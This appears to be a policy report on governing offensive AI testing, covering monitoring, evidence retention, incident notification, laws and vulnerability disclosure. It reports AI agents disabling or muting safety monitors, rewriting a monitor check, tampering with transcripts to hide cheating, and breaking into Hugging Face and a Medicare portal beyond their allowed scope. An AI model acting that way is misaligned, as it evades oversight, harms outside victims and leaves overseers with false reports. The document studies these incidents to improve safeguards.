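Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that in the first case, the monitor kept running and recording its findings, but its warnings no longer reached anyone. In the second, a helper agent also rewrote an automated check that the monitor was present so that it instead checked that the monitor was absent. Neither case received the top severity rating, so neither set off an automatic stop.

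When a monitor fails, staff can easily take the lack of alerts to mean that the test is going well. A monitor should therefore send a regular signal to show that its alerts still get through, and the run should end if the signal stops. OpenAI's automatic reviewer can halt work when an agent tries to disable monitoring. In October, the company was still building a system to end any job that lacks required monitoring. That system would also deal with the cases mentioned in The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), in which agents launched software with monitoring already switched off.

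Records need similar protection. During the July incident, agents tried to alter their own transcripts to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both findings could be right, because an intact log may accurately record the command a model appeared to give while the machine carried out a different one. Investigators therefore need at least one record made outside the model's workspace, such as a log from the network gateway.

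The testing unit should not hold the only copy of its records, since anyone judging the unit can't rely on evidence the unit could edit. Most losses will probably be accidental. When OpenAI's engineers rebuilt the server in July, they cleared the message board, but they had already preserved the old server's storage. A less careful team could have destroyed the best evidence of what the agents had been doing. The records may also matter in court. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

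A workable arrangement is to copy transcripts, network logs and alerts, as the test runs, to storage controlled by the security department or internal audit. The unit running the test can read these copies but cannot change or delete them. The test environment can only add records, and no machine that a test might reach should hold the storage system's credentials. Because the transcript of a hacking test may contain a working attack on real software, few people should have access to the copies, and the system should log each access.

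People will need help to read so much material. The outside investigators relied heavily on AI agents to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the agents included one that had taken part in the hack. The investigators did not believe it had deceived them but could not be certain. Where possible, a company should use a different model to review the records and have people check a sample of its conclusions against the logs.

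For every serious alert, the record should also show when the alert arrived, which staff saw it, what they concluded and why, and who accepted their advice. OpenAI has published the advice its on-call staff gave on 27 June but not their reasons. If nobody wrote their reasons down at the time, the Safety Advisory Group will find it hard to tell whether the staff made a reasonable mistake or ignored an obvious danger.

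## Telling victims, authorities and the public when a test does harm

After responders stop a test that reached somebody else's systems, the owners of those systems may still need to change passwords, repair a flaw or warn their own customers. Often they don't know that anything happened. The developer has five duties, roughly in this order: contain the harm, tell the people affected, tell the authorities, publish an account, and correct that account as more facts emerge.

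A developer may have to contain an incident beyond its own network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 stored credentials and attack tools in a stranger's account on another service. OpenAI had to preserve that material as evidence and then remove it from public view. A developer may also have to notify more people than it first appears. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named only Hugging Face as a victim. A week later, the company added that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other tests.

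Victims should hear first because they can act on partial information. For example, they can change a stolen password without knowing why the model stole it. Authorities can warn other organisations with the same weakness. Publication helps other developers look for the same problem, as OpenAI's statement helped Anthropic.

### How long each step took

The table separates the time a developer took to discover the harm from the time it then took to tell anyone. All dates are in 2026, and the Medicare dates are Australian.

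| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and three organisations | OpenAI and the Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 11 July | April (earliest case) | 19 June |
| Developer discovered it | 20 July | 23–24 July | By 12 August |
| Developer notified the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| The public heard | 21 July | 30 July | 24 September |
| **Harm to discovery** | 9 days | About 3 months | Up to 54 days |
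| **Discovery to notice** | Same day | 3 days | At least 29 days |
| **Discovery to publication** | 1 day | 6 days | At least 43 days |

A board that sees only the total time from harm to notice can't tell which part of the company to fix. Slow discovery usually means that nobody was watching the test properly, while a delay after discovery means that somebody knew about the harm and had not yet told the victim. That person is often an executive or a lawyer, not a tester.

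The Hugging Face column makes OpenAI look quicker than it was, because Hugging Face had already detected the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The two companies disagree less about what happened next than the press coverage suggests. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, wrote that OpenAI did not know of the hack until Hugging Face informed it weeks later. OpenAI says its responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already changed two of the credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and the gap was nine days.

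Anthropic had identified all three incidents by a Friday and notified the organisations the following Monday. Although the delay was short, the company affected by the most serious incident could have used the weekend to lock its systems. The model had taken credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the company's live data, and the company had not noticed. When Anthropic published its account, it had still been unable to reach one of the three organisations.

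Neither company's account of these incidents gives a date for notifying an authority. Anthropic lists its contractor, the victims and the software registry among those it told. OpenAI's detailed timeline includes no report to any government.

Corrections took weeks in both cases. Anthropic did not find its fourth incident until August, about seven months after it happened. On 28 July OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe as the Hugging Face attack. That statement covered only what it had reviewed by then, and within about two weeks it found the Medicare breach as the review continued.

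### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach happened while OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one task was an ordinary research question about how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but when it had trouble finding them, it accessed non-public parts of a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme.

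Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The model got into a government server between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The size of that review is a fair excuse for slow discovery, but it doesn't explain why the government remained unaware for another 29 days of a hole in its server that OpenAI knew about.

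At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. It used this address even though its own model had exploited the flaw it was reporting, and the email described the matter as a "security vulnerability". Staff found the email about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm that the flaw was real. The prime minister's office heard about the matter nine days after the email arrived.

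The notice also seems to have been wrong about credentials. In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed any. But IT-Online reports that OpenAI's later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the notice might have left its passwords unchanged.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September, 12 days after the email. The article dates the breach to 18 July, probably a slip for 18 June, the US date when the model got in. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach after a call with Sam Altman. The tabled messages show officials had worried OpenAI might publish first.

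The direct harm was small. The portal held aggregate statistics, and neither OpenAI nor the government found that the model had seen anyone's medical records. The government still closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems. Albanese also wanted to know why the government had not detected the breach itself, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response. It said it had blocked live internet access in these research environments, and that its current monitoring would have paged staff.

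In July OpenAI had acted faster, reporting the flaw in its compromised server software to the maker within a day. Security teams regularly report flaws to software makers, so they know whom to contact, but few companies have a routine for telling a foreign government that their model has broken into its systems.

A developer can write that routine in advance. The head of security should have the authority to notify a victim without approval from the testing unit, the press office or the chief executive, and should have to do so within 24 hours of a reasonable suspicion. Lawyers can edit the message in that time but not hold it. The first notice to Services Australia could have been short:

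- An OpenAI model broke into your Medicare statistics server on 19 June. We did not authorise this.
- It ran commands, read internal files and wrote at least one file. The times, addresses and file names are attached.
- We have not ruled out that it took credentials. Please change all of those stored on the server.
- The flaw it used may still be open. Instructions for reproducing it will follow through a secure channel.
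- This engineer can answer questions at any hour. We will phone you today and send an update tomorrow.

If nobody confirms receipt within a day, the developer should call the country's cyber-security agency. That would also have helped with the organisation Anthropic couldn't reach.

### Which laws reach a test

Several laws can apply before a developer releases a model, but they were mostly written for larger disasters or for human hackers.

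| Law | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days after discovery, to the state's Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
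| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same incidents as in California | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duty since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
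| EU data-protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware, to the data-protection authority | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In force since 2018 |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access to a computer without authorisation | No duty to report | Up to a year in prison for simple access, and much longer for serious damage | In force since 1986 |

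SB 53 covers testing because it applies to any developer that has started training a large enough model, but its triggers are high. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of the three cases came near that. The deception trigger fits the Hugging Face incident better, since agents tampered with their transcripts. But it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it excludes tests designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so that exclusion might not apply. The developer judges all this first, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

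The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, adds deadlines. Developers who follow it send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Hugging Face attack looks like a five-day case. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that an internal prototype was never on the market. A regulator could answer that the test moved into real-world conditions when the model reached the internet, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, took part.

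Data-breach law puts the main duty on the organisation responsible for the data, which in these cases was the victim. The 72-hour notification deadline starts when that organisation learns of the breach, so a developer's silence also delays the warning to the people whose data the model took. The developer may also have duties if its transcripts now contain that data. In the Medicare case the model reached no personal information, so breach-notification rules would hardly have applied.

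Computer-misuse law covers the break-in itself, but prosecutors normally have to show that a person intended the access. OpenAI did not intend its model to enter the Medicare portal, though KBIA reports that the Australian inquiry would still consider whether the company could face criminal charges. Prosecutors could more easily argue intent if a developer kept running a test after learning that its models were attacking strangers.

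None of the AI laws in the table requires the developer to tell the victim. Reports under these laws go to governments, which mostly don't share them. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the public doesn't see reports made under the European code. A company could meet every deadline without telling a firm that it had been hacked, so the company's own rules and its contracts with outside testers have to include a duty to notify victims.

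### An exemption for structured testing

Two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill on 23 July that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous model shut down. The bill came days after OpenAI's disclosure, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). It would also require incidents to be reported, with an exemption for tests.

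The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give large developers 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the department, with penalties of up to $2 million a day. Covered incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from monitors, and loss of control. Incidents during testing are exempt, because each of these counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

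TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the bill might therefore not cover the event that helped prompt it. This was probably unintentional, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

There is a good case for exempting some tests from reporting, because testers provoke sabotage and concealment on purpose to learn whether a model is capable of them. In Anthropic's deliberately weakened test environment, Claude Mythos 5 used outside files or credentials in roughly 700 scenarios. If each one required a federal report, officials would receive hundreds of reports about a test that worked as planned, and the developer would have a reason to run fewer hard tests.

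That argument fails once a test harms somebody outside the test. Hugging Face suffered the same break-in whether OpenAI called the activity a test or a product. Developers also run their newest models with the fewest safeguards during tests, so an exemption for testing removes some of the most dangerous activity from the reporting duty. Companies could also be tempted to describe more of their internal work as testing to avoid reporting it.

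The Hugging Face attack might still count despite the exemption, because the draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and OpenAI had lost control of the environment by the time its agents reached the internet. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and a benchmark with set tasks and a scoring system sounds structured. It is even less clear whether the Medicare breach would count. It happened during training and evaluation, it caused far less than $100 million in damage, and the model was pursuing the goal it had been given, by means nobody had approved. Deleting the exemption might not be enough to cover that case.

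Moran's second bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has a narrower exemption. The draft dated 23 June would require a report to the Commerce Department within seven days when a model tries to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access. It exempts behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in public use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in public use. The reporting requirement also covers serious near misses that the developer's own safeguards did not prevent. In return, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, although prosecutors and victims could still use evidence they found independently. That seems a reasonable trade for early, candid reports.

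A clearer rule would depend on where the effects occurred. Behaviour would need to be reported only if it reached a system outside the approved test environment, even if the developer owned that system. This rule would cover both the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, but not the 700 cases in Anthropic's weakened environment, as long as their effects remained inside it. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have a chance to rewrite the exemption.

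### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has also begun publishing cases that no law requires it to publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 cases on OpenAI's disclosure page by 16 October. Most dated from May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked its first request. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct, which risks teaching a model to do the same thing. In another, on 26 June, a model found someone's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it, reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI found this incident in September.

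These disclosures are embarrassing to publish, and they contain dates and excerpts of the models' reasoning that other developers can use. But OpenAI chooses which cases to disclose. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), the company gives priority to new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. Those criteria are sensible for a research journal, but they would allow OpenAI to leave out repeated break-ins of a familiar kind, which matter just as much to their victims as new ones.

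A similar case had already come to light in early September. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the episode, and Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports the company's explanation that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour OpenAI had reported before. OpenAI promised a disclosure framework the day after the researchers published, and released one on 16 September. Global News adds that OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library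 of software packages.

OpenAI says that the series is not comprehensive and that readers should not infer from it how often models misbehave. The nineteen cases could be nearly all of the serious ones or a small fraction of them. The published accounts also leave some victims unnamed. OpenAI did not identify the government website in the hospital-bed case, and it did not immediately answer when Fortune asked for the name. There can be good reasons to withhold a victim's name, but outsiders then can't ask the victim when OpenAI got in touch.

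The company could fix much of this without publishing more details of attacks. It could keep a register of every incident in which a model went beyond its permitted scope, and publish quarterly totals by severity and the number of runs it had searched. For each serious case, it could give the dates when the harm began, staff discovered it, the victim acknowledged the notice and any authority received a report. The Medicare entry would then have shown a gap of at least 29 days between discovery and notice, whether or not OpenAI thought the case was interesting enough to write up.

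## Deciding what happens to the results of offensive research

A developer whose model has broken into a company should warn that company at once. When offensive research finds a flaw that nobody has used yet, the developer has more options. It can tell the software's maker, share the finding with a government, give it only to selected defenders, publish it, or keep it secret. The team that found the flaw shouldn't make this decision alone, because it may want public credit for the discovery or a flaw to use in its next test.

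| Choice | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the maker | The maker, and its users once they install a repair | Users, if the maker does nothing | The developer's head of security, under a published rule |
| Share it with a government | Agencies that defend networks, and agencies that spy | Users, if the government keeps the flaw for spying | A senior executive outside research, with written terms |
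| Restrict it to defenders | The chosen organisations | Everyone else who runs the same software | An executive outside sales, under published criteria |
| Publish it | Defenders everywhere, but also attackers | Users who have not installed a repair | The head of security, on a date set in advance |
| Withhold it | Whoever can use the flaw | Every user | A board committee, for a limited time |

Most security researchers combine two of these. They tell the maker first and publish later, and they argue mainly about how long to wait.

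### Project Zero's deadline

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, including software made by Google's competitors. Google Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting software makers decide when to publish details of a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore gave makers 90 days, after which it would publish the technical details whether or not a fix existed.

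By July 2025 the team had recorded 2,131 reports under that deadline and had published only 95 of them before a fix was available to users. It had extended the deadline ten times, allowing the most time, 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. Makers may also have sped up for other reasons, but they had much less reason to act quickly under the old arrangement.

The deadline holds software makers accountable to their users, who can see when a maker knew about a flaw and didn't fix it. It also constrains Project Zero, which cannot easily give a friendly company more time than a rival. The same rules apply to Google's own products, and Google's other engineers don't normally get early notice of flaws in outside software they rely on. Willis (2025) announced in July that the team would name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report,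 so anyone can notice when a deadline passes. However, Project Zero would face no penalty beyond embarrassment if it broke its own rule.

Google Project Zero changed its disclosure rule in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). The team now publishes a bug's details on day 90 whether or not the maker has fixed it. Previously, a maker that met the deadline got 30 more days after its fix before the details came out. If a maker releases a fix on day 83, users now have one week to install it before the details are public, instead of 30 days. The deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

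Project Zero says that language models help attackers find the same flaws it finds and quickly turn a published repair into an attack. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Makers replied that a harsh deadline could reveal flaws before they were repaired, or push makers to fix Project Zero's reports ahead of more serious ones. The gradual schedule gives them time to prepare, but they may still have to put Project Zero's reports first.

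### Thousands of flaws at once

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a similar rule for the flaws its models find. From 1 January 2027, makers will get 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90. The target is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maker doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator. The policy leaves Anthropic plenty of room to deviate, including for any "compelling security-related reason".

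OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default, on the grounds that complex flaws may take longer to repair. This is easier on software makers, many of whom are volunteers, but it leaves no date to which anyone can hold them or OpenAI.

The number of flaws makes any deadline hard to meet. Anthropic reported that by 2 November 2026 its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, including many that the firms had not checked, and knew of 629 repairs, about one in eight. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* reports that security researcher Marcus Hutchins responded to Project Zero's new deadline by warning that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Anthropic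 tries to agree on a pace with each project and to attach a proposed repair.

Anthropic has not always kept to its existing 90-day deadline for publishing flaws. In June VulnCheck, a security company, found ten that had passed the deadline unpublished. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Anthropic said it was giving makers another 30 days on overdue serious flaws. The extension probably protected users, but Anthropic will find its new 30-day deadline for serious flaws harder to keep.

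VulnCheck could check because Anthropic keeps a public ledger. For each flaw, Anthropic publishes a hash, which is a short code calculated from the flaw's details that doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the details haven't changed. Withdrawn entries stay on the ledger. The ledger can't show a flaw that Anthropic never entered, so somebody outside the unit should compare the ledger with the unit's records from time to time.

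### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Governments also find flaws that their spies and police may want to use. The US government decides what to do with these flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. An agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. A secretariat at the National Security Agency notifies the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five more to agree or object. If they can't agree, a board drawn from the agencies votes, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Every year, the agencies review each decision to withhold a flaw.

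Rob Joyce, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in a statement that Sauter (2017) reproduced in *Document*. He listed four groups of interests: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. Joyce opposed withholding every flaw, but he thought that disclosing them all would be "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", partly because rivals would keep theirs and might be using different ones.

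The process makes the agency that found a flaw answer to other agencies, some of which, such as the Commerce Department, have good reason to want it fixed. Makers and the public have no vote. In its first public count, for the 2023 financial year, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws but did not say how many it had kept secret. Policy analyst Andi Wilson noted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) that the charter was "policy not law", so any administration could rewrite it.

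An AI company could copy the requirement that people with opposing interests debate whether to keep a flaw secret before anyone does so. It should review each secret monthly, though, because another model may find the same flaw within weeks. A company that reports a flaw to a government should also tell the product's maker the same day. The charter allows agreements with outside partners to limit disclosure, so a careless confidentiality clause could help keep a flaw unpatched.

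### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws. This was a broader decision than what to do with any single flaw. Nolan (2026) reported that the company feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely. It therefore kept the model from the public and gave selected organisations a head start on repairing their software.

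Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners in this programme, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that "build or maintain critical software infrastructure" also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

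Anthropic chose the recipients, and its launch page gave almost no criterion beyond a short description of the additional organisations. Anthropic's documentation, quoted by WaveSpeedAI, described access as invitation-only. A hospital supplier or a small software project that Anthropic had overlooked could not apply, and had no decision to appeal against.

The criteria improved as the programme grew. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries. It said that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements, which the announcement didn't list.

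In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access and published who could apply for each, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). The lowest level is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. The second adds authorised simulated attacks. The highest, for organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, has the fewest restrictions, and Anthropic reviews applicants together with the US government. In 50 attempts at simulated cyber operations, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded four times with the lowest level of access and 34 times with the second. Existing Glasswing members, whom Anthropic had chosen under its vaguest criteria, moved to the highest level without a new review for models they already used.

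Glasswing members, who had access to the restricted model, also had confidentiality agreements, which they had requested, according to an Anthropic spokeswoman quoted in Tech Brew. Under these agreements, a bank outside the programme might have been running software that a member already knew was unsafe. Anthropic loosened the agreements in May so that members could share findings more widely. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had privately pressed for this.

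Anthropic no longer decides alone who has access to these models. The US government later used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved.

### Access through a vendor

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a few people in a private chat group gained access to the model. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April, and *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed its account. One member of the group worked for an outside contractor to Anthropic. The group combined that person's access with information from an earlier leak at Mercor, an AI training company, to guess the model's web address. The group's members had reportedly used the model ever since, though not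 for attacks.

Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of access through a vendor's systems. *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* says the company told PYMNTS on 22 April that it had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond its vendors. The phrase "a report" suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic learned of the intruders from journalists two weeks after they got in.

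David Lindner, head of security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. But the group got in through a vendor, so vetting Glasswing's members would not have stopped it. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, which doesn't follow from a contractor's misuse of a login.

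A developer needs a list of every person and machine that can reach a restricted model, including those at vendors. Each person should have their own login, which expires when their task ends, and the developer should never rely on a hard-to-guess address for protection. A specific person should be responsible for comparing actual use with the list every day, so that if an unlisted account runs the model for two weeks, the developer can say who should have noticed.

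### Publishing the lattice results

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data using problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Engineers are adopting it because they expect it to withstand quantum computers, and two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are based on it. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum method that solves some lattice problems faster than earlier methods, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the method could not be extended to threaten widely used systems, but that it lowered the company's long-term confidence in the kind of lattice behind both standards.

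A single maker can usually repair a flaw in a program, but a weakness in a mathematical problem affects everyone who relies on it, and replacing a standard takes years. Publication made sense here because attackers could not use the method and defenders needed time to plan. Anthropic had sent drafts to the US government and to several cryptographers. The cryptographers' drafts went out on 16 November, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

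A new panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, published its own assessment on the same day as the papers. It agreed that the attack fell far short of breaking either standard and advised organisations to continue moving to quantum-resistant encryption. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that the number of quantum operations needed for an attack would have at least 302 digits. The panel also warned that it expected researchers to improve the method, which people who read only as far as "no practical consequences" might have missed.

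Readers could therefore compare Anthropic's claims with a second opinion, which they couldn't do for its choice of Glasswing members because nobody had offered one. The panel is independent of Anthropic, and its members serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). Several had seen the findings in advance, which was necessary to assess them in time. But The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'* notes that the panel's website didn't explain how it would select cases or publish findings, or whether it had any formal authority. In Bovens's terms, the panel could judge the papers but not make Anthropic answer its questions or face consequences.

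It also assessed only the mathematics, not Anthropic's handling of the announcement. That went badly. Rumours were already circulating when an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the panel's website on 29 November. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. He said the post was not an announcement, but by then people were speculating that AI had broken the encryption they relied on. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, later asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle". Anthropic could have prevented much of it with two sentences saying that a theoretical result was coming and that it threatened no system in use.

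Chris Peikert, a member of the panel, had called on AI companies ten days earlier to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, and to give academics access to their best models. Both would help, because outsiders can check a published proof but can't tell how extensively a company has used an unreleased model to look for other ways to break the standards. A long record of failed attacks would be useful evidence that a standard is sound.

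### Selling the model that finds the flaws

Anthropic finds software flaws, sells access to the models that find them and warns the public about what such models can do. In April Sam Altman, who runs its main competitor, called its promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Glasswing members who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic's June announcement of new members also promoted Claude Security, its bug-finding product. Shorter disclosure deadlines may help sales too, since software makers with 30 days to fix a serious flaw have more reason to pay for an AI model that writes fixes.

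Anthropic replied in June that other companies would probably have comparable models within six to 12 months and might release them without protections. Defenders needed the head start, and nobody yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting its best model, at least for a while.

There is good evidence that the danger was real. Mozilla said it had repaired 271 flaws in Firefox that it found with Mythos Preview. In July Anthropic published an attack, found with the same model, on HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant method for digital signatures. HAWK's designers, who had no reason to help Anthropic sell anything, withdrew it from the US standards process the next day, according to Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate*.

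The evidence for Anthropic's larger numbers is weaker. Anthropic said that Glasswing members had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that the true impact was probably at least five times higher. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the data came from a survey of a limited number of members. Outsiders can check the open-source flaws as Anthropic reveals them, but they can't check most of the flaws in members' private code.

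The timing is also hard to judge from outside. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the same month that it said the safeguards weren't ready. The engineers may have been close to finishing them, but a customer couldn't have distinguished that from a release driven by commercial pressure.

The conflict of interest is a good reason to take some decisions away from the people who profit, though not to dismiss the findings. Google has a similar conflict when Project Zero reports flaws in a competitor's product, and it handles this by setting the same deadline for everybody and giving its own engineers no early access. An AI developer should likewise keep its sales staff out of decisions about when findings are released and who receives them. It should also have an outside reviewer check any public claim about how dangerous a finding is before the press office uses it.

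### A decision record

Suppose Heron, the fictional model from the approval example, finds a flaw in Pelican, a fictional free program that 3,000 hospitals use to move X-ray images. Two volunteers maintain Pelican. Heron's developer follows Anthropic's 2027 deadlines and writes this record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A damaged image file lets a stranger run commands on a Pelican server. Severity: critical. |
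| Verification | Two security engineers reproduced the attack on 30 December. They found no sign that anyone is using it. |
| Who knows | Four named employees. The working attack is in restricted storage, and nobody may use it in other tests. |
| Decision | Tell the volunteers on 4 January 2027 and send a proposed repair. Publish on 3 February, or when they release a repair if that comes sooner. |
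| Government | Warn the national cyber-security agency on 4 January, without the working attack, on written terms that limit its use to defence. |
| Rejected choices | Withholding the flaw, because another model could find it. Publishing now, because hospitals have no repair. |
| Conflict of interest | The developer sells a security scanner to three of the hospitals. Sales staff took no part in the decision. |
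| Decided by | The head of product security, who does not report to research or sales. |
| What would change the dates | No reply by 19 January: call an outside coordinator. Signs of an attack: switch to a seven-day deadline. Good progress on a repair: extend once, to 17 February. |

The sales team hears about the flaw anyway and asks to warn its three customers early. The head of product security refuses, because the other 2,997 hospitals run the same software and a leak from any of the three would put them all at risk.

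The volunteers reply on 8 January. On 1 February they have a repair that works on most servers, and they ask for the extension. They release the repair on 12 February, and the developer publishes a short warning that day to tell hospitals to install it. The developer holds back the full technical details until 14 March, 30 days after the repair's release, because a hospital can't always restart a server on the day a repair comes out.

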